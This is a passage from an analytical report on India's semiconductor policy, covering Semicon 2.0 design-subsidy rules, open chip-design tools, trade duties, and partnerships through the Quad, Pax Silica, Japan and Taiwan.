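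The government itself set the target of 100 companies, though some people consider the number of approvals a poor test. Swarajya's *Should DLI Scheme For Semiconductors Chase Innovation or Just Numbers?* (2025) notes the view that the government is right to put quality first, and a few successful chip companies would be worth more than 100 weak ones. However, the approved companies have yet to show large sales.

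In Pacific Forum's *Enhancing Semiconductor Technology Protections in India* (2025), Harsha Singh reached much the same conclusions as the Takshashila researchers, though the paper is not fully independent of Takshashila because it draws on Manchi and Kotasthane's book. Singh interviewed officials, founders and investors, and found that the scheme favoured established, low-risk businesses while young companies struggled to raise venture capital. Singh also studied six intellectual property disputes and found that Indian companies have great difficulty getting redress when someone steals their designs, a problem that changes to the subsidy would not solve.

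### What changed under Semicon 2.0

Before the government settled the new rules, it considered replacing some grants with loans and equity (buying shares in the companies). Founders generally welcomed the extra money, but telecomlive's *Semicon firms caution govt against rigid DLI framework* reported that they feared inflexible rules and official delays would deter venture capital funds. The founders also wanted support to continue for companies already in the first scheme.

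Krishnan's main reason for the change was that the old limit of ₹15 crore would cover very little of the cost of designing an advanced chip. He said the government would invest alongside approved venture capital funds and let them choose the companies, because officials lacked the capacity to do so.

The rules published by the India Semiconductor Mission address several of the earlier criticisms.

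| Issue | Rule from 2021 | Rule from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of commercial design firms | Over 50% held by Indian citizens living in India | "Owned and controlled" by Indian citizens or Overseas Citizens of India |
| Management | C-DAC | ISM, with C-DAC assisting |
| Development funding for start-ups | Up to ₹15 crore, paid back after the company spends it | Up to ₹15 crore in advance, in stages, with equity investment beyond that |
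| Payment on sales | 6% falling to 4% | 9% for five years |

Overseas Citizens of India are foreign nationals, mostly of Indian origin, who hold a special long-term status. Admitting them could help engineers who have built careers abroad and want to start companies in India. The start-up with ₹20 crore of annual sales would now receive ₹9 crore over five years instead of ₹5.2 crore, if its chip is a new product.

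Kotasthane says the government "adopted half" of the ownership reform he wanted, because it dropped the numerical limit but kept a test of control. That may overstate the change. The 2021 rules defined "owned" as holding more than 50% of the capital, and if officials apply the same definition again, the old limit will remain in a looser form.

The new rules let a company leave the scheme if it wants to sell to a foreign buyer. A start-up that had received ₹15 crore in seed funding could leave by repaying 1.5 times that amount, or ₹22.5 crore, though it could have to pay more if the government also held shares. Larger companies can take royalty financing, under which they pay the government 5% of the product's revenue until they have repaid 1.5 times the support they received. A company that received ₹100 crore would need ₹3,000 crore in sales to repay that amount.

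Kotasthane thinks these exit terms are too harsh on companies that have to change course in a downturn. He also objects to the rule that commercial designs and all their files must remain in India, because foreign investors often ask start-ups to move their intellectual property to places such as Delaware or Singapore. He warns that officials may be too cautious as shareholders, since government auditors can treat a failed investment as misconduct, while venture capital funds expect most of their investments to fail.

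Part of the conflict of interest also remains. For strategically important chips, C-DAC will manage the bidding and own the intellectual property jointly with the winning company. C-DAC cannot use the designs commercially unless the company breaks its contract, but Kotasthane expects joint ownership with a state body to deter private investors.

Finally, a subsidy on sales helps only if someone buys the chips. Indian electronics makers tend to choose established foreign suppliers with reliable track records. In The Economic Times's *DLI-backed chip companies call for government procurement support* (2026), founders asked the government to help create demand and warned that many firms might otherwise struggle to stay Indian-owned. If they are right, better access to customers could do more than an ownership rule to keep designs Indian-owned.

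Several of these changes match what the Takshashila researchers had recommended, but this does not show that their recommendations caused the changes. Krishnan attributed the new funding to the cost of advanced chips and the limits of his own staff, and Singh had also called for more support for early-stage companies. Drishti IAS's *Revamping India's Semiconductor Design Scheme* (2024) turned the researchers' 2024 article into study material for civil service candidates on 24 January, the day the article appeared. The government now wants to reach 200 chip design companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt To Target 200 Chip Design Startups, Companies Under Semicon 2.0* (2026).

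### Open tools

Semicon 2.0 will continue to give start-ups access to commercial EDA software through contracts with the suppliers. This lowers the cost but leaves Indian designers dependent on a few foreign companies, whose governments could restrict access. Kotasthane therefore wants India to work with partners on open alternatives to EDA software and licensed processor designs. He also proposes funding an open design for a graphics processor, the type of chip that does much of the computing for AI.

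Much of the groundwork for designing processors exists in RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use without paying a fee. An instruction set is the list of basic operations that a processor can perform. Companies that use ARM's instruction set need a licence from ARM. With RISC-V, an Indian company can design a processor, own the design and run software written for other RISC-V chips. InCore already sells such designs, and its customers have had them made at nodes from 180 to 16 nanometres. Only the instruction set is free, so a company still has to design a processor around it or buy a design from a firm like InCore.

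Open EDA software would be a larger undertaking. Anyone could use, inspect and change the code, and no supplier could withdraw the licence. The tools would have to be very reliable, though, because designers also use them to check for errors, and a missed error can ruin an expensive production run.

Designers also need a process design kit, a set of files describing what a particular fab can make. It specifies, for example, how close together two wires can be and how the fab's transistors behave. Fabs usually share these kits only under confidentiality agreements, because the files reveal details of their manufacturing process. The Takshashila Institution's *The Imperative of Open-sourcing Chip Manufacturing Processes* describes the lack of affordable access to these kits as a key obstacle for start-ups and universities, even when they have EDA tools.

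An open process design kit for Tata's Dholera fab would let students and small companies design chips for the fab before it opens, and some of them might become customers. But the fab's process technology comes from Powerchip, so Tata would probably need Powerchip's permission to publish the kit.

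## Trade policy and foreign partnerships

The Takshashila researchers also want India to import chipmaking machines and materials more cheaply and to work more closely with the countries that supply them. Kotasthane and Gargeyas (2022) argue in *Harnessing trade policy to build India’s semiconductor industry* that trade policy and technology transfer matter as much as subsidies but get less attention. They wrote five months after the Cabinet approved Semicon 1.0. They say that state support does not always make an industry grow, whereas trade and technology transfer have made chip companies more productive and lowered prices. They attribute Taiwan's and Japan's success to relatively open markets.

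The Takshashila Institution's opinion piece *For World to View India’s Potential as Semiconductor Powerhouse*, from about the same time, recommends that India first make its general trade policy friendlier to technology companies and then write a trade policy specifically for semiconductors.

### How an import duty can hurt exports

Suppose a company builds an advanced packaging plant in India for ₹5,000 crore, of which ₹3,000 crore pays for imported machines. A 10% duty (an invented rate) would add ₹300 crore, or ₹30 crore a year if the machines last ten years. A plant that earns ₹1,000 crore a year from exports would have to raise its prices by 3% to recover the money, while a competitor in a country without the duty could keep its prices the same. Packaging is a low-margin business, so absorbing the cost could use up much of the profit.

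The duty would also cancel about a sixth of the subsidy. Semicon 2.0 pays 35% of the cost of an advanced packaging plant, or up to ₹1,750 crore in this example. The government could refund the duty to exporters, but they would still have to pay it first.

Sahu and Karandikar (2023), in *Analysing India’s Position on the Information Technology Agreement*, cite the Lerner symmetry theorem and summarise it as showing that high duties on a manufacturer's inputs act as a tax on its exports. The theorem strictly applies to a uniform tariff on all imports, but a duty on inputs alone can have a similar effect. Sahu and Karandikar also write that Indian manufacturers often spend their incentives on import duties.

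### India's quarrel with the technology trade agreement

India joined the Information Technology Agreement (ITA-1), whose members promise to remove tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecoms equipment and related goods, in 1997. It has since kept or imposed duties on some products, arguing that these products did not exist when the agreement began. When Sahu and Karandikar wrote, printed circuit boards entered India duty-free, except those meant for smartphones, which faced a 15% duty. In April 2023 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against India over such duties. The complainants included Japan and Taiwan, both of which the Takshashila researchers want as chip partners.

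India did not join ITA-2, a 2015 expansion of the Information Technology Agreement that covers newer kinds of chips. Its commerce ministry said that the original agreement had "almost wiped out" the Indian industry and that China was the real winner.

Sahu and Karandikar reply that Malaysia and Vietnam also joined and did well. Vietnam exported no electronics in 1990 but $131 billion worth of electronics and communications equipment in 2021. India had removed tariffs on many finished products while still taxing the parts, which made it cheaper to import a finished device than to build one. It also lacked an industrial policy to help manufacturers compete.

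These comparisons do not isolate the effect of tariffs. Taiwan and China gave their manufacturers extensive state help, and China was already exporting more than $100 billion of such goods before it joined in 2003. Mexico never joined, but became the world's 11th-largest exporter of these goods through other trade agreements. Sahu and Karandikar also concede that India joined before its companies were ready to compete. Their evidence supports low duties on parts and machines as one part of an industrial policy, and they do not ask India to give up its subsidies.

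They recommend that India:

- within two years, remove duties that conflict with the spirit of ITA-1, such as the one on smartphone circuit boards;
- over one to three years, study how joining ITA-2 would affect other industries, such as medical equipment;
- over two to five years, negotiate trade agreements with countries that lead in the products India needs.

India has attracted chip companies even though it belongs to neither of the two big Asia-Pacific trade agreements, RCEP and CPTPP. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers its progress more impressive for that reason. Subsidies covering up to 70% of a fab's cost can outweigh a modest duty, but the duty matters more to suppliers and small exporters that receive less support.

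### The Quad proposal

Kotasthane set out his fullest plan for cooperation in an April 2021 paper on the Quad. A month earlier, the four governments had set up a working group on critical technologies without saying which technologies it would cover. He wanted it to start with chips, because the members' strengths complement each other and success with chips could build trust for harder subjects, such as rules on how governments use technology.

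| Country | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, EDA tools, and three of the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment | High manufacturing and packaging costs |
| Japan | Light-sensitive coatings, etching gas and silicon wafers | Little chip design (1% of global fabless revenue in 2018) |
| Australia | Silica, gallium and indium deposits, and materials research | No large chip companies and few specialists |
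| India | Design engineers and some electronics assembly | Little intellectual property and no large commercial fab |

Kotasthane based his recommendations on three principles. The first is to build a secure shared ecosystem instead of separate national industries. The four Quad governments would jointly fund fabs at different nodes across their countries, and fabless companies from the Quad could get preferential access to them. The governments would also cooperate on standards for RISC-V and gallium nitride manufacturing.

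For the second principle, Kotasthane borrows a metaphor from Nitin Pai, Takshashila's director. During the pandemic, pairs of countries opened "air bubbles" for travel between them. Pai suggested that India likewise form "bubbles of trust" with individual partners and later join them. The Quad has no leading-edge manufacturing, so Kotasthane would bring in Taiwan and South Korea to provide it, and Taiwan and the European Union for research and design standards.

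The third is that governments should do only what companies can't or won't do. They could issue visas to chip engineers faster, relax limits on technology transfer and speed up patent examination. A joint fund could make EDA tools cheaper for companies in all four countries. Governments could also align their rules on export controls, trade secrets and contracts so that companies feel safer working across borders.

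Kotasthane foresaw three obstacles. Each country might pursue self-sufficiency, especially the United States, which already leads in design and equipment. Some officials might want to wait for Taiwan, South Korea and the EU, though he thought only the Quad countries had a clear enough motive to outpace China. And disputes over data protection and digital markets could hold up cooperation on chips.

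### From a shared plan to national subsidies

On 24 September 2021 the Quad leaders announced a Semiconductor Supply Chain Initiative to map the four countries' capacity and find weak points. In *The Quad Makes the First Siliconpolitik Move*, Kotasthane welcomed it as a shift away from national self-sufficiency. He proposed that a Quad consortium manage a joint Supply Chain Resilience Fund and plan new plants. While the United States concentrated on the newest nodes, the consortium could build fabs for analog and memory chips at 45 nanometres and above in India, Japan or Australia.

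He did not say how much each country would pay or how the consortium would choose among them. These questions are difficult because a finance minister would have to explain to voters why their taxes were paying for jobs abroad. He said the plan depended on the United States loosening its restrictions on technology transfer. The precedent he cited was AUKUS, the defence pact under which Washington agreed to share sensitive technology with Australia and the United Kingdom.

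The first obstacle Kotasthane listed soon appeared when India approved Semicon 1.0 less than three months after the Quad summit. The United States and Japan also funded plants at home. In September 2024 the Quad leaders welcomed a memorandum of cooperation on a contingency network for semiconductor supply chains. The network may help governments respond to a shortage, but it falls well short of the jointly funded fabs he had proposed.

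### The United States and Pax Silica

India has also worked directly with the United States. In 2022 the two countries launched an initiative on critical and emerging technologies, iCET. In February 2025 Modi and President Donald Trump announced another, called TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology). In their joint statement, they promised trusted supply chains for chips and minerals but gave few specific steps on chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this understandable because the two countries were already making steady progress. According to Pacific Forum (2025), the American companies Intel and Lockheed Martin are backing a planned plant in Odisha for glass substrates, the bases on which some advanced packages sit.

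US policy was unpredictable over the same period. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put India in a middle tier of countries that needed licences to buy advanced chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. In September Trump renewed his threat of a 100% tariff on imported semiconductors. Pacific Forum warned that the tariff could disrupt India's young industry.

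In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on technology supply chains, without India, which some commentators saw as a snub. In the Takshashila Institution's *Pax Silica Minus India* (2025), Kotasthane saw no cause for alarm and suggested that leaving India out might be a temporary bargaining tactic in trade talks. He also wrote in slides that month that India's design centres would keep the country a major node "PaxSilica or not".

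He linked to a different view from the former diplomat Syed Akbaruddin. In NDTV's *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub*, Akbaruddin asked whether India was gaining control of important parts of the supply chain fast enough for others to treat it as a partner and not just a customer.

India joined in February 2026, two months after the launch, so Kotasthane was right that its absence was temporary. Akbaruddin's question remains open, however, because foreign companies own most of the design centres, and Kotasthane has himself warned that the United States can restrict sales of the chips those companies design in India. India can therefore be indispensable to the companies while its government has little control over the chips.

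The Pax Silica declaration is mainly about AI. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, counted seven uses of "artificial intelligence" in it and one of "semiconductors". The declaration also covers minerals, energy, data centres and transport. Bhandari sees it as a way to spread American AI technology and limit the use of Chinese technology. It promises India access to the whole range of AI technology, with no licensing requirement so far.

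In the Takshashila Institution's *Investigating the Potential of Pax Silica* (2026), Kotasthane reproduces his interview with SPAN, a magazine published by the US Embassy in New Delhi. He supports Pax Silica because trusted partners could specialise in different stages of the supply chain and keep enough spare capacity to cope with disruption. He wanted something similar from the Quad, on a smaller scale. He thinks Pax Silica could work for mature nodes, minerals and digital infrastructure, but expects it to struggle at the leading edge, where duplicating the most advanced plants may be physically impossible in any reasonable time.

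He also told the embassy's magazine that Pax Silica was "light on executable policy". In April 2026 Taiwan and the major European economies were still outside it, and he warned that without such members it could become a paper tiger. He proposed practical work that members could do together:

- map their supply chains;
- accept each other's standards for trusted chips and AI systems;
- align export controls so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another;
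- coordinate their checks on investment from outside the group.

If India aligned its export controls with those of the United States, Indian companies could lose customers that the Indian government has no reason of its own to refuse. In *India Must Remain Strategically Autonomous in the Pax Silica Framework*, Desai (2026) welcomes access to advanced technology but wants India to keep its freedom of action. Bhandari expects India to avoid a crippling dependence on the United States, and says Washington should assure buyers that it won't arbitrarily withdraw technology they have adopted.

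### Japan

Kotasthane considers Japan a particularly good match for India. In his December 2025 slides, he pairs Japanese equipment makers, such as Tokyo Electron and SCREEN, and materials suppliers, such as JSR and Shin-Etsu, with India's plan to develop those industries. Semicon 2.0 now subsidises plants that make equipment and materials, which may give Japanese suppliers a reason to build in India.

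He also expects Indian interest in nanoimprint lithography, which presses a patterned mould into a coating on the wafer instead of projecting the pattern with light. He reasons that India is developing new processes and has no old ones to replace. This reasoning applies better to research lines and later fabs than to Dholera, which will use processes that Powerchip already has.

Japan and India could also train people together, as both need fab engineers and technicians. Kotasthane suggests a joint research academy for chip design and new materials, along with commercial projects in areas such as chiplets. Japan's chip design industry is small, so Indian designers would fill a gap. The slides include no budget or timetable for these proposals.

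### Taiwan and the danger of a blockade

In March 2022, Arjun Gargeyas argued in Firstpost's *Taiwan's lucrative chip industry faces threat from China* that India should work with Taiwan. His first proposal was a free trade agreement, which he wrote could lower India's still rather high duties on chipmaking equipment, ease technology transfer and let Taiwanese companies train Indian workers. He advised the two countries to build analog fabs at older nodes, such as 65 nanometres, because other governments were already competing for Taiwan's leading-edge plants. Around that time, the press reported on a $7.5 billion Taiwanese investment in an Indian fab, according to the Takshashila Institution's *On Semiconductors, India Needs to Reboot Trade Policies*.

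The project that went ahead, the Dholera fab, is close to what Gargeyas recommended because it will make analog and logic chips at mature nodes, according to Tata Electronics' *Semiconductor Foundry*. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) describes Powerchip's role as a transfer of manufacturing know-how and training. However, Tata and Powerchip signed their 2024 agreement without an India-Taiwan free trade deal. A large subsidy and a willing Indian investor were enough for this first fab, though lower duties could still help the many suppliers it will need.

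Dependence on Taiwan is also a risk. Krishnan (2026) writes in *Can India become the next semiconductor hub after Taiwan?* that the island makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and that its companies TSMC and UMC are important at mature nodes too. Kotasthane estimates that a Chinese blockade or invasion would cause shortages lasting at least two to three years. He calls this a "black swan", an unlikely event with very serious effects.

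He recommends that the government have a flexible fund ready to help Indian chip companies and start-ups keep operating during a shortage. He also recommends that it combine Indian companies' orders and encourage them to use fabs outside Taiwan. A small start-up has little chance of getting scarce production capacity by itself, but a large combined order might interest a fab in another country.

Companies would have to do much of this work before a crisis. Engineers design a chip for a particular fab's process, so moving it to another fab can mean redesigning and retesting it, which a start-up may not be able to afford. The Dholera fab would help only with the mature-node chips it can make. If a blockade came before it was running smoothly, it could also lose access to the Powerchip engineers it relies on.

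### When partners compete

India's partners also want chip plants of their own, and they can withhold technology. Kotasthane himself expects more export restrictions.

He argues that the subsidy race cannot last, because companies will keep asking for money to run costly, half-empty plants until governments find this too expensive and return to specialising. Meanwhile, India can develop in stages over about two decades, starting with packaging, then mature-node fabs, then more advanced ones. The United States and Taiwan concentrate on newer nodes, which leaves India some room to compete in older ones.

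But this could take a long time. TSMC's continued expansion in Arizona shows that a rich country can use trade pressure as well as subsidies to attract more investment. If the United States put a high tariff on imported chips, an Indian plant could lose American customers even if it made a different kind of chip from the American fabs.

His position on export controls has changed more. In 2021 he hoped that the United States would relax its rules for Quad partners. In the Takshashila Institution interview he still says that depending on trusted partners is not a strategic weakness. The AI Diffusion Rule makes that hard to accept without conditions, because the United States restricted India's access to chips while the two countries had a technology partnership. His 2025 proposal for India and Japan to develop open design tools would give India some protection if a partner imposes new restrictions.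 It would not help with machines or advanced chips, which India would still have to buy.

In its *Siliconpolitik Project*, the Takshashila Institution proposes that India use its strength in chip design to gain leverage, and Kotasthane thinks talent is the quickest way to gain it. He says the United States could be short of 300,000 engineers and 90,000 skilled technicians by 2030. If Indian engineers become essential to the industry, other countries will have more to lose by cutting India off.

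The government would find this leverage difficult to use. It could not easily withhold the work of engineers at foreign companies without putting the engineers' jobs at risk, and the companies could move some of the work to other countries. Kotasthane recognises part of the problem and wants more of the engineers' work to go into products that Indian companies own.
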